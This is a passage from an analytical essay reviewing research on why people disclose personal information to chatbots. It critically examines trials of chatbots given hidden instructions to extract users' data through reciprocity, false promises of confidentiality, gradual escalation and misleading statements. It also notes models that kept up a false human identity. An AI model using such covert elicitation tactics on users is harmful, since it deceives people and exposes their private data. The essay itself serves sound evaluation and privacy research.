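- The chatbot tells an equally intimate story about an unnamed person and then asks.
- The chatbot makes an impersonal remark of the same length and then asks.

If the first two versions do equally well, the example is probably responsible. If the first does better than both the others, reciprocity is the more likely cause. Zhan and colleagues have tested a chatbot instructed to reciprocate with human participants, but it followed a whole strategy, so their test cannot isolate the effect of a single move as this comparison can.

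### A listener that does not judge

One of Chiu and Foote's participants said of Replika that "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Researchers suspected long before chatbots were common that people would confide in machines for this reason. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that compared answers given on a computer with answers given to an interviewer or on paper. They expressed the difference in each experiment as an effect size:

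*(average disclosure on the computer − average disclosure in the other format) ÷ standard deviation*

An effect size of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary. The overall effect was 0.33 in favour of the computer, or 0.21 after Weisband and Kiesler removed six studies with unusual results. It was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews, but only 0.20 compared with paper forms. Since paper forms also involve no interviewer, most of the benefit seems to come from the interviewer's absence. The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), as one would expect if people were avoiding embarrassment.

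In those experiments the computer differed from the interviewer in many ways. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, isolated the effect of what people believed. Participants had a spoken health interview with an animated character on a screen. Half were told that software controlled it, and half that a person in another room was watching and choosing what it said. Regardless of what participants were told, software ran some of the interviews and a hidden operator ran others. People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged (an average questionnaire score of 16.5, against 18.6 for the others) and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether software or a person actually controlled the character made no difference to either result.

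More than a third of the 239 people recruited were excluded from the analysis, many because they did not believe what they were told about who was in control. The study also used questionnaires, which measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. The same group's journal study of virtual interviewers did look at disclosure, and USC Today, the university's news service, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing the conversation. Researchers usually cannot check such answers, so they assume that people who admit to more symptoms are being more honest.

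People may also report more to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) studied US National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. They answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the official military form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer that first built rapport. They reported the most symptoms to the interviewer. The researchers credit rapport, because the anonymous form offered similar protection from the consequences of answering. However, the analysis included only 24 people, and all of them met the interviewer after filling in the anonymous form, so they may have found their symptoms easier to mention because they had just thought about them. The interviewer's questions were also worded slightly differently.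 In a second, larger sample, the difference only approached statistical significance.

The advantage of machines varies. In Weisband and Kiesler's review, the effect was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and significantly lower in those from 1992 to 1994, though it did not disappear. They had expected familiarity with computers to shrink the effect, but it was no smaller among the students in their sample, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults. Making a machine more like a person can also reduce its advantage. In one experiment Weisband and Kiesler describe, people revealed less to a talking face on a screen than to the same interview in text. In another, cited by Gratch and colleagues, people's efforts to look good increased over time with an animated character and decreased with a text system. Other researchers have found that people disclose more to a human than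 to a robot or a voice assistant.

People's willingness to disclose also depends on the kind of information. A chatbot won't tell the user's friends what they said, but the company behind it receives everything the user types. Chiu and Foote's participants mostly understood this. They talked to their companions about sex, family trouble and mental health, but many withheld full names, photographs or social security numbers, and some used false names. Freedom from judgement should therefore increase disclosure of embarrassing facts much more than of identifying ones, and a tester who counts both together could miss the effect.

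To isolate the effect of being observed, a tester can give everyone the same chatbot and truthfully tell a random half of the participants that a member of staff will read their conversation as it happens. That half should disclose fewer embarrassing things. However, participants in a research trial generally know that researchers will read the transcripts later. They are all observed to some extent, so a trial may underestimate what people would tell the same chatbot at home.

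### Feeling understood

Being free from judgement might stop people from holding back, but it doesn't explain why they would want to say more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American users. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told one about grief or trauma. Yet most did not believe that the chatbot felt anything or cared about them.

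Participants shared personal things mainly when they felt understood, such as when the chatbot remembered details, asked perceptive follow-up questions or named a reason for their feelings that they had not mentioned. A supportive tone also helped, but not always. When a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with the user's frustration instead of fixing the problem, a few participants felt manipulated, and one said that it made them less open. Some found it easier to confide in something without feelings, but one was less willing to discuss trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake.

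Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and had no comparison group. The causal direction is also uncertain. A chatbot can reply more perceptively to people who have told it more, so people who disclose a lot will tend to feel better understood, even if that feeling doesn't affect what they say next.

An experiment could settle this by varying the replies to the same kind of message. The tester would randomly and independently vary whether a reply picks up on the user's particular situation and whether its tone is warm. If the interviews are a good guide, neutral replies that pick up on the user's situation should still draw out more personal information than neutral, generic ones. An evaluation that flagged only emotional language would then miss an important cause of disclosure.

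A few participants assumed that the developers of an empathic chatbot would take more care of their data. One said this about Flourish, an app whose responses they found empathic, and was more wary of ChatGPT. Testers should therefore keep the chatbot's name and description the same in every version, because even before the conversation begins, a label such as "wellbeing companion" could make users more willing to disclose personal information.

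### Questions that look casual

A question can get people to disclose more simply because it does not feel like a request for private information. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) tested this on 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website who took a survey called "Test Your Ethics". The survey described 16 kinds of behaviour, from littering to tax fraud, and asked how unethical each one was. Half of the participants also had to say directly, yes or no, whether they had done it. The others saw two copies of the rating scale, one for people who had done it and one for people who had not, and could answer on only one. Their choice of scale revealed whether they had done it, but it looked like a detail of the rating.

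On the nine intrusive questions, people were on average 1.48 times as likely to admit to the behaviour when asked indirectly. For instance, admissions of cheating on tax rose from 12.9% to 21.7%, and of making a false insurance claim from 2.6% to 6.2%. The 1.48 is an average of the ratios for each question, so rare admissions that more than doubled raise it a lot. The average admission rate rose less, from 19% to 24%. On harmless questions, the two groups did not differ significantly.

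Most participants had also given an email address, and the risk of answering was the same in both groups. In three further experiments, John and colleagues made the misleading cue stronger by varying the look of a website. People disclosed more on an unprofessional-looking site, even though others who judged its security considered it more dangerous. The effect disappeared when the researchers got people thinking about privacy at the start.

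For chatbots, this predicts that users will reveal a sensitive fact more readily while answering some other question than when asked for it directly. A budgeting chatbot might ask how much the user owes, or it might offer one plan for people with debts and another for people without, and ask which looks more useful. There is a good reason to ask the second question if the plans really differ. To measure the effect of the wording, a tester should ask for the same fact in both ways, keep the rest of the conversation constant, and repeat the comparison with some harmless facts. If the indirect wording also draws out more about favourite foods, it is probably just easier to answer.

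Consent forms make this hard to study. John and colleagues did not use them because a form might have made every participant think about privacy, which would have hidden the effect. They also cite earlier research in which people who were assured of confidentiality were less willing to answer a questionnaire than people who were not. A trial with chatbots built to collect personal data can hardly omit consent. Using the same form for every group keeps the comparison fair, but the difference between casual and direct questions may be smaller than in ordinary use, so the published results should include the form's wording.

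### The privacy paradox

People often say they are deeply concerned about privacy and then disclose a great deal, which researchers call the privacy paradox. John and colleagues report that questionnaires on privacy concern predict actual disclosure only weakly at best.

People who tell a chatbot personal things may still care about their privacy, because behaviour is not a stable measure of how much they value it. *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) found in a series of experiments that people put markedly different values on the privacy of their data depending on the order in which they considered the options. They also valued privacy more when they already had it than when they would have to acquire it, which is known as an endowment effect. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015), a review, argues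 that people are often unsure both of the consequences of disclosing and of their own preferences. Their concern about privacy therefore depends on context, and companies and governments can influence it. On this view, neither a survey answer nor a disclosure reveals a fixed preference.

Some people who tell chatbots a lot about themselves still care about privacy. Many of Chiu and Foote's companion users talked freely about their feelings but guarded their identities, so just counting their disclosures would make them seem careless. Others were resigned, and a person who thinks companies will get the data anyway may worry about privacy and still see little point in holding back.

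A privacy questionnaire therefore cannot replace observing what people disclose in a test, and it is unlikely to explain much of the difference in what participants disclose. If testers use one, they should normally give it after the conversation, because thinking about privacy beforehand could change what people say. Giving it beforehand to a random half of participants would show how large that change is.

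## How much do chatbots instructed to draw out personal information obtain?

Two trials have measured how much personal information people disclose to chatbots with hidden instructions to collect it. One compared these chatbots with ordinary ones to measure the effect of the instructions. The other gave every chatbot the hidden goal and compared different tactics for pursuing it. Both found large effects, although some of the headline figures mean less than they appear to.

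### A trial of twelve chatbots

Zhan and colleagues, at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València, built twelve chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three models:

- The **benign** chatbots had ordinary instructions and no task of collecting anything.
- The **direct** chatbots asked for personal information in every exchange.
- The **user-benefit** chatbots answered the user first and then asked, because people will often trade some privacy for something useful.
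- The **reciprocal** chatbots also answered and then asked, but they showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

The reciprocal chatbots promised confidentiality, which would be a lie in a real data-collecting service. The experiment therefore tested a false assurance together with a warm manner.

The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could run them on university computers and keep participants' data there. All three had safeguards, but these did not prevent them from drawing out personal information.

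The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They accepted only those who had used chatbots before and had a good record on at least 500 earlier tasks. They excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, mostly for failing attention checks or barely talking to the chatbot, which left 502 people, or 40 to 45 per chatbot. People with such records may be unusually willing to answer questions, but this would apply to every group.

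Each participant talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience with it. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about privacy, trust and how truthful they had been. The researchers then explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. The researchers mainly measured the number of personal details in each conversation, using a language model built to extract information from text.

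### What people disclosed

The benign chatbots obtained very little, with most conversations close to zero. All three kinds of collecting chatbot obtained significantly more.

Much of this difference probably exists because the instructed chatbots asked for personal information, while the benign chatbots rarely did so in about 85% of their conversations. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hidden instruction makes a chatbot collect more personal information, but collecting more does not by itself mean that the chatbot misled anyone. A person who gives their age because a chatbot asked for it may have understood quite well what was happening.

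The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts of personal information, and both collected significantly more than the reciprocal ones. The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbots to collect the most. One possible reason they didn't is that the direct chatbots also addressed the user's request before asking for personal information in 54.1% of cases, without being instructed to.

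The reciprocal chatbots' lower total is more surprising. They followed the same two steps as the user-benefit chatbots but added empathy, and most research on self-disclosure suggests that people say more to a sympathetic listener. The three kinds of collecting chatbot did not differ significantly in how often they requested personal data, so the reciprocal chatbots did not clearly ask less often.

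The kind of question each chatbot asked may explain this. The reciprocal chatbots tended to follow up on whatever the participant was worried about, while the others were more likely to ask for a name, an age or a city. A participant who answers four questions like that adds four items to the count, while one who spends four messages describing a quarrel with their sister may add only one or two, despite revealing more. If this happened often, the count would understate the reciprocal chatbots' success.

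Across all groups, participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. The researchers suggest that participants were more careful with sensitive details, that the chatbots asked for them less, or both.

### Differences between the models

Llama 3 70B obtained significantly more personal information than either smaller model, and the two smaller models did not differ significantly from each other. Two patterns in the transcripts may explain the larger model's lead. Mistral 7B usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, but once the participant asked it something, it tended to go back to answering questions and stop following its instructions. Llama 3 70B kept asking for personal details, and often asked several questions at once. One participant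 complained, "Most people just ask one question at a time".

People who talked to the 70B model were more likely to think it asked for too much, but they did not trust it significantly less or see it as a greater privacy risk.

The trial provides limited evidence that larger models are better at collecting personal information. Mistral 7B comes from a different company, so the only comparison within one family is between the two Llama models, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). The trial does show that persistence matters. A tester who reads only the first few messages would probably overestimate a model like Mistral 7B, which asks early and then stops.

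### Trust and false answers

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, but participants liked them less. People who used them were more likely than people who used the benign or reciprocal chatbots to feel that the chatbot asked for too much, asked irrelevant questions and had no good reason to ask. They also saw a greater risk to their privacy. Participants trusted the direct chatbots less than the benign or reciprocal ones, and the user-benefit chatbots less than the benign ones.

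The reciprocal and benign chatbots did not differ significantly in how much people trusted them, or in how relevant and justified their questions seemed, though a trial of this size could have missed a small loss of trust. Yet the reciprocal chatbots asked for personal information about as often as the chatbots that people distrusted.

Participants' comments were consistent with the ratings. Discomfort with the questions appeared in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots. One person found it odd and distracting when the chatbot suddenly asked for their contact information during a conversation about their siblings, in which they had already given names, addresses and childhood memories. Another wanted advice on changing jobs and said they had expected questions about their skills, "not my name and age".

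Nobody described the reciprocal chatbots' questions as uncomfortable. A few people found these chatbots' stories about others inauthentic, and one asked a chatbot why it wanted information that an AI did not need.

Some participants protected themselves by giving false or incomplete answers, and they reported doing this more often with the direct and user-benefit chatbots. One gave a name but said it was "fictitious for safety reasons", while others gave an age range instead of an age, or said only that they came from a small city. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information, mostly by comparing what people told the chatbot with their Prolific records. Of these, 17 came from the user-benefit group, 16 from the direct group, 4 from the reciprocal group and 3 from the benign group.

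These numbers are not rates of lying, because the benign chatbots seldom asked for a name or age and so gave people little reason to make one up. The gap between the reciprocal chatbots and the other collecting chatbots is more informative, because all three kinds asked often. But Prolific's records cover only basic facts such as age, gender and country. If the reciprocal chatbots asked about these less, participants had fewer chances to tell lies that the researchers could detect.

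The false answers also suggest that people took the chatbots seriously. Many participants hid facts that Prolific already held and the researchers could see, so they were presumably protecting themselves from the chatbot or whoever they imagined was running it.

### Was the reciprocal chatbot the most effective?

Of the three kinds of chatbot instructed to collect personal information, the reciprocal ones obtained the fewest details. By that measure, the paper's abstract is wrong to call strategies based on the social side of privacy "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". The paper acknowledges elsewhere that the reciprocal chatbots obtained "less but more truthful data".

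They might still have collected the most *true* information, which depends on two quantities:

*true details = details collected × share of them that are true*

The paper's text gives neither the average number of details each kind of chatbot collected nor the share that were false, so the published results do not show which kind collected more true details. For example, if a direct chatbot collected ten details and 60% were true, it would have six true details. A reciprocal chatbot whose details were 90% true would have more if it collected seven (6.3 true) but fewer if it collected five (4.5 true).

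In the slides for their conference talk, Zhan and colleagues again call the reciprocal chatbot the most effective, and support this with quotations from participants who enjoyed the conversation. The quotations are evidence only that it was pleasant to use. Pleasantness could matter a great deal to a company that wants users to return, since a chatbot that collects a little in each conversation may collect more over a year than one people abandon after ten minutes. But each participant had only one session, so the trial could not show whether they would have returned.

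The results suggest that the reciprocal chatbots obtained far more personal information than the benign ones, with little apparent loss of trust. This makes them the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on user complaints to detect the problem, but it doesn't mean they obtained the most information. A single ranking would hide this difference, and its order would reverse depending on what the evaluation counted.

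The ranking may also depend on the model. For a later comparison, the researchers chose the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots that ran on Llama 3 70B, because these had been the most successful at getting people to disclose. This seems inconsistent with the overall result, in which direct chatbots collected more than reciprocal ones, unless the reciprocal instructions worked much better on the large model. The paper's text does not give the totals for each of the twelve chatbots that would be needed to check this.

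### The "12.5 times" figure

King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The figure does not appear in the paper, and the release does not give its source. The researchers may have calculated it from their data, but readers cannot check it against the published results.

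Even if the calculation is correct, a ratio describes this result poorly because the benign chatbots obtained so little. Suppose they collected an average of 0.4 details per conversation and the most successful chatbot instructed to collect information averaged five, a ratio of 12.5. If the benign average were 0.8 instead, the ratio would fall to about six, although the difference would only shrink from 4.6 details to 4.2. Stating both averages would be clearer.

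"Up to" also implies that 12.5 comes from the most extreme of several comparisons. The release later calls the reciprocal chatbots the most effective, so a reader could easily assume the figure describes them. It might instead come from a direct or user-benefit chatbot, since these collected more overall.

### The comparison with a web form

Zhan and colleagues also compared their chatbots with an optional web form, a more familiar way of collecting personal data. They showed the form to another 50 people and told them that any details they gave would make a chatbot's answers more personal. Only 12 of the 50 (24%) provided any. They report that over 90% of participants disclosed personal information to the chatbots instructed to collect it.

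The 90% figure covers only two of the nine chatbots instructed to collect personal information, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions on Llama 3 70B. Thirty-nine of 40 people disclosed some personal information to the user-benefit version, and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal version. The researchers chose these two because they were successful, so the average across all nine may well be lower.

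The two groups were also in different situations. People with the form could skip it with one click before receiving anything in return, while people with a chatbot had to talk about something, and it is hard to get useful advice without saying anything about oneself. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon ideas, which already revealed that they were getting married. A comparison with the benign chatbot on the same model would better test the instructions, but the paper's text does not give the share of people who disclosed anything to it.

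Another comparison in the paper is invalid because its two figures measure different things. It compares the 6% of people who completed every field of the form with response rates of over 80% for the chatbots. The chatbot rates are the average share of personal questions that participants answered (84% for the user-benefit version and 88% for the reciprocal one). Someone who filled in 14 of the form's 15 fields would have answered 93% of its questions but would not be counted in the 6%.

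The difference in depth is more convincing. Only three people used the form's open text box, and each wrote a short sentence, such as "I like country music". The participant who wanted honeymoon ideas told the chatbot how old the couple had been when they met, how their friendship had developed, and that their mother still opposed the marriage. A form could collect such details too, but its designers would need to know in advance which questions to include. The form did not prevent lying either, as all three people who completed it gave false information.

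### Fixed and adaptive tactics

*Power of Words* reports a trial that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran in November 2024 with 84 Chinese adults, mostly university students. Each person had nine conversations in Chinese about study, work and everyday life. As in the London trial, participants believed the study was about their general experience with chatbots and learned its real purpose afterwards.

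Some participants talked to a chatbot that sought a particular type of personal information, such as financial details, and others to one that sought any type. The chatbots also differed in their tactics. Four each used a single tactic throughout: moving gradually from harmless topics to sensitive ones, making false statements for the user to correct, mentioning what other people do, or misleading the user to prompt a disclosure. A fifth switched among these at random, and a sixth, the adaptive chatbot, chose among them based on how the user responded.

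The seventh chatbot, which served as the comparison, also had the hidden goal, and the researchers had designed its replies to seem unintrusive. It lacked only the tactics. The trial therefore measured how much the tactics added to a chatbot that was already trying to collect information, not how much an ordinary chatbot would have obtained.

When seeking a particular type of information, the chatbots with tactics obtained at least one item of that type in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the chatbot without tactics. The paper's headline claim of a 205.4% increase comes from this comparison.

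The same passage of the paper gives a second set of figures, in which the adaptive chatbot succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, the other five in between 46.2% and 63.3%, and the comparison chatbot in 32.7%. The paper does not explain why the comparison chatbot has two success rates. In the second set, the six chatbots with tactics average about 57%, which is only about 75% higher than the comparison chatbot's rate. The chatbots with tactics succeeded more often in both sets, but the size of the effect is much less certain than a reader would assume from the 205.4% figure alone.

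Other numbers are also difficult to reconcile. The paper reports that the chatbot that mentioned what other people do obtained the targeted type of information in 53.5% of conversations, but it gives an average of 0.31 targeted items for that chatbot. If that average is per conversation, as it appears to be, at most 31% of conversations could have contained a targeted item. The paper also reports that the chatbots with no particular target obtained more information, but its averages are about two items per conversation for them and about three for the targeted chatbots.

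The sample is also small. Seven kinds of chatbot and two kinds of goal make 14 combinations, which leaves about six people in each if the researchers divided them evenly. Nine conversations per person do not make up for this, because someone who is open in one conversation will probably be open in the others. Disclosure rates varied widely between people, with the lowest only 12.9% of the highest, so one very talkative or very guarded person in a group of six could change the result considerably. The ranking of the individual tactics is therefore not reliable, although chance is less likely to explain the whole gap between chatbots with tactics and those without.

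The researchers also did not check whether the items were true. Participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information, but the London trial found that how often people give false answers can vary a lot with the chatbot's approach. If the same happened here, some tactics may have obtained less real information than their success rates imply.

### Some information was much harder to obtain

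In *Power of Words*, how much a chatbot gained by seeking a specific type of information depended on the type. The table gives the share of conversations in which people disclosed each type.

| Type of information | When the chatbot sought this type | When it sought no particular type |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
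| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating, such as passwords | 43% | 0% |

Almost everyone talked about their lifestyle whatever the chatbot sought, so the 98% success rate for lifestyle information means very little. Chatbots seeking authenticating information succeeded less than half as often, but people hardly ever disclosed any unless the chatbot sought it. They did so in 4% of conversations when it sought tracking or medical information, and in none when it had another target or no target. A test that combined all six types of information in one score would mostly measure how much people talked about their habits, and could miss a chatbot that had started to obtain passwords.

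The amount of information obtained also varied with the topic of conversation. The targeted chatbots obtained an average of 0.89 targeted items per conversation about study, 0.76 about work and 0.54 about everyday life. The researchers suggest that study and work lead more naturally to questions about matters such as money or achievements. Testing only one topic could therefore give a misleading result.

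In one of the paper's examples, a user who wanted help managing their time before exams gave a phone number in exchange for reminders that the chatbot could not send, much as the student with the revision timetable did. In another, a user was organising project files when the chatbot offered to synchronise them if the user shared their work login. The user refused because company policy did not allow it, and the chatbot dropped the subject. A firm rule about one kind of information seems to have protected this user better than suspicion would have, since they showed no sign of distrusting the chatbot.

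The paper also reports that results did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concludes that the method works equally well with different models. However, GPT-4o wrote every reply participants saw, while the Qwen models only did background tasks such as judging the user's state and helping to choose tactics. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model could carry on such a conversation by itself. In the London trial, where each model wrote its own replies, the choice of model did affect the results.

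### Did people fail to detect it?

According to *Power of Words*, participants "failed to detect the manipulation", but the trial did not ask them whether they thought the chatbot was trying to obtain personal information. This claim is based mainly on ratings of trust, satisfaction, usability and effort, on which the adaptive chatbot did about as well as the comparison chatbot or better.

A person can notice that a chatbot is trying to get personal information and still be satisfied with it, perhaps because they think the advice was worth it or don't care. Equal ratings are also weaker evidence that people didn't notice than they would be if the comparison chatbot had been benign. Both chatbots had the same hidden goal, so the ratings would still have matched if people had noticed it in both and minded equally.

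The statistics offer little support either. For the chatbots with a particular target, ratings differed significantly between tactics on every measure according to the paper's text, but its table shows no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or negative opinions. With around six people per group, the trial could easily have been too small to detect a difference.

Participants' comments are more useful, and they suggest that at least some people noticed the chatbot was asking for information. One accepted an innocent reason, thinking that it was asking for more information so that it could help better. Another found it "hard to refuse" because it seemed so enthusiastic. The tactics may have done much more to hide the purpose of the questions than to hide the fact that the chatbot was asking them.

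The London trial has the same gap. Its questionnaire covered privacy risk, trust and whether the questions seemed relevant and justified, but not whether the chatbot had a hidden aim. *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a blog post that the researchers' group, HASP Lab, wrote with help from ChatGPT, nevertheless states that many participants "didn't realize" that the chatbot was steering them towards personal topics. The trial doesn't establish this. It showed that people were less worried by the reciprocal chatbots, but they may have noticed the questions and found them reasonable.

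### Newer models

Both trials used models that were far behind the frontier by late 2026. Zhan and colleagues compared their models' replies to invented user messages with GPT-4o's and found them similar. However, no participant in that trial talked to GPT-4o, which is also old now.

A current model would probably be better at drawing out personal information if it complied with the instructions. Mistral 7B lost track of its instructions after a few exchanges, which is much less likely with newer models. The direct and user-benefit chatbots annoyed people with abrupt questions, and a more capable model should be better at fitting questions into the conversation. But newer models may refuse such instructions more often, and people who have used chatbots for longer may have become more careful. Results from 2024 models cannot show whether chatbots would now obtain more or less personal information.

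Some evidence suggests that commercial models released after Llama 3 would still follow a deployer's instruction to deceive users. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to pose as a human. Each model faced five scripted challenges 20 times, most of them asking whether it was an AI, and none ever admitted that it was. Because the test concerned a false identity and used scripted challenges, it does not show how much personal information these models would obtain from real people.

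No direct replication of either trial appears to have come out in 2026. Among related work, *Disclose with Care* (2026) concerns privacy controls meant to help people manage what they disclose to chatbots that conduct interviews. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is closer, because its participants talked to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive, but it studied changes in people's beliefs and used fictional everyday scenarios. In the consent form, the researchers also promised not to ask for identifying information such as names and addresses, which a replication would need to count.

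## How should the information a chatbot obtains be scored?

In the London trial, the direct chatbots collected more personal details than the reciprocal ones, but people also lied more to the direct ones. Which kind looks worse therefore depends on how a tester scores the answers. The tester has to choose what to count and how to find it in a transcript, then decide how much each piece of information matters, whether it is true and whether the chatbot needed it for its task.

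### What counts as one item

The coarsest score records only whether a conversation contains any personal information. This is easy to code but soon reaches a ceiling. In *Power of Words*, 97.3% of conversations with the targeted chatbots that used tactics contained some personal information, so the measure could hardly separate one tactic from another. A tester can instead record which categories of information the user revealed, such as financial or medical. That suits a chatbot that targets a particular category, but a user who reveals a salary, a debt and an inheritance scores the same as one who only mentions a student discount.

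Zhan and colleagues counted every item in a conversation, using 103 categories that they drew from privacy laws, US government guidance and research on which information people consider sensitive. An item count can distinguish a chatbot that learns someone's age from one that learns their life story. But the count depends on how finely the categories divide information. A user who says they live in Lyon has stated a city and implied a country, which could count as one item or two. Totals from trials that use different category lists are therefore not comparable.

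*Power of Words* counted how often items appeared, so a fact that a user mentioned twice may have counted twice. It is safer to count each distinct fact once per conversation, in the most precise form the user gave. Under this rule, someone who says "in my twenties" and later "23" has disclosed one item. The tester can record separately how many times the chatbot asked.

Users also disclose facts about friends and relatives, who usually don't know and haven't agreed. Testers should count these facts separately. Combining them with facts about the user would make the total partly reflect how much people talk about their families, but leaving them out would ignore the people with the least say over the disclosure.

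Counting the items a user discloses does not capture what they reveal in combination. Zhan and colleagues decided not to publish their transcripts because removing names and addresses did not reliably make people anonymous. They give an invented example of an academic who mentions the year of a doctorate, a promotion, a popular online course and a recent move to industry. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but someone could identify the academic by searching for them together. Testers can account for this by also judging, for each conversation, whether a stranger could identify the user from it.

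### Finding the items

Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so Zhan and colleagues extracted the items with a language model, NuExtract. To check it, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, five for each chatbot, and compared the results using Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

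A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most messages contain nothing personal. Suppose a human coder finds personal information in 10 of 100 messages. A tool that never flags anything agrees with the coder on 90 of them, but its kappa is 0. Now suppose a better tool flags 10 messages, including 8 of the coder's 10. It agrees with the coder on 96 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, because both would flag a message 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The better tool's kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78, even though it misses a fifth of the messages the coder flagged.

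NuExtract reached a kappa of 0.818. Microsoft Presidio, which predates large language models, reached only 0.32, so a trial that relied on Presidio could have produced quite different totals.

Zhan and colleagues argue that 0.818 is good enough because they wanted to compare chatbots, not to establish exact totals. This holds if the tool makes similar errors with every chatbot, but it might not. A reply such as "34, from Leeds" is easier to process than a long story about a quarrel, and the direct and reciprocal chatbots drew out different amounts of each. One overall kappa cannot reveal such a bias, and 15 conversations per strategy are too few to measure it well. The study also used only one human coder, so that coder's mistakes count as correct answers. *Power of Words* had two people code the same 20% of its conversations, with a kappa of 0.85, before one of them coded the rest.

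Testers should also report recall, the share of real items that the tool finds, for each category and each chatbot. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that removes unneeded personal details from the requests AI agents send to outside services. Its standard detector's recall ranged from 0.43 for direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, to 0.70 for locations. With a detector like that, a chatbot that asked for phone numbers would look less intrusive than one that asked for addresses, even if people answered both equally often. Some disclosures also contain no obvious keyword. Li and Xu give the example of a cancer hospital's name, which implies a diagnosis.

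### Weighing sensitivity

A plain count of the personal details a chatbot obtains gives a hobby the same weight as a health condition. Knowing someone's hobby rarely gives anyone power over them, but disclosure of a health condition could affect their job or relationships.

One way to rank information is by its legal protection. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (EU, 2016) prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. These categories are ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits financial details and passwords, so a score that copied it would count union membership as sensitive but not a bank PIN.

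Li and Xu weight each type of information from 1 to 4. Health, financial details and direct identifiers get 4, while age, occupation, street addresses and family ties get 3. Habits and daily schedules get 2, and vague contextual hints get 1. They say that the special categories receive a 4, but their table gives family ties a 3 and habits (including substance use) a 2, even though it links both to Article 9. Financial details get a 4, although Article 9 omits them. These choices may be sensible, but they do not follow from the law.

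The order of such weights is easier to defend than the distances between them. If a health condition counts 4 and a habit counts 2, two habits count as much as one health condition, and no measurement supports that ratio. Li and Xu tried 110 variations of their weights, and the ranking of the methods they compared never changed. This supports their comparison, in which one method did better than the others throughout, but it is weak evidence that a ranking would hold when one chatbot obtains many trivial facts and another obtains a few serious ones. Their score also simply adds up the items, although they acknowledge that a name and a health condition reveal more together than separately.

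Asking people for their views doesn't produce a single set of weights either. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) showed people two versions of the same message and asked which protected privacy better. At least five people judged each pair, and agreement was below 80% in over half of cases. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents rated their chatbot conversations as more sensitive than their religious or political views, both of which the EU puts in its most protected group.

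Testers should publish unweighted counts for each category, and totals under several sets of weights chosen before they collected any data. If the chatbots rank in the same order under every set, readers don't need to decide which set is right.

### Checking whether answers are true

Zhan and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had given the chatbot false information. To check the answers, they randomly picked 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they had not, and compared facts in their transcripts with records held by Prolific, the recruitment site. Of the people who admitted giving false data, 41 had disclosed something checkable, and 40 of these had given false data. Of those who said their data was real, 20 had disclosed something checkable, and 17 of these had given data that matched the records. In total, 57 of the 61 people who could be checked (93%) had described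 their own behaviour accurately.

This supports asking people directly, which takes little effort. But the 93% comes largely from people who admitted to lying, and few people would admit to a lie they had not told. The result for people who did not admit to lying is more relevant to how far a tester can trust apparently genuine answers. That result was 17 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%. The three mismatches may not all be lies, because people move or change jobs without updating their records.

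The check also classifies people rather than individual pieces of information, yet someone who invents a name may be truthful about an illness. The researchers could not use Prolific's basic records to confirm anything about health, income or family, where a true answer would matter most.

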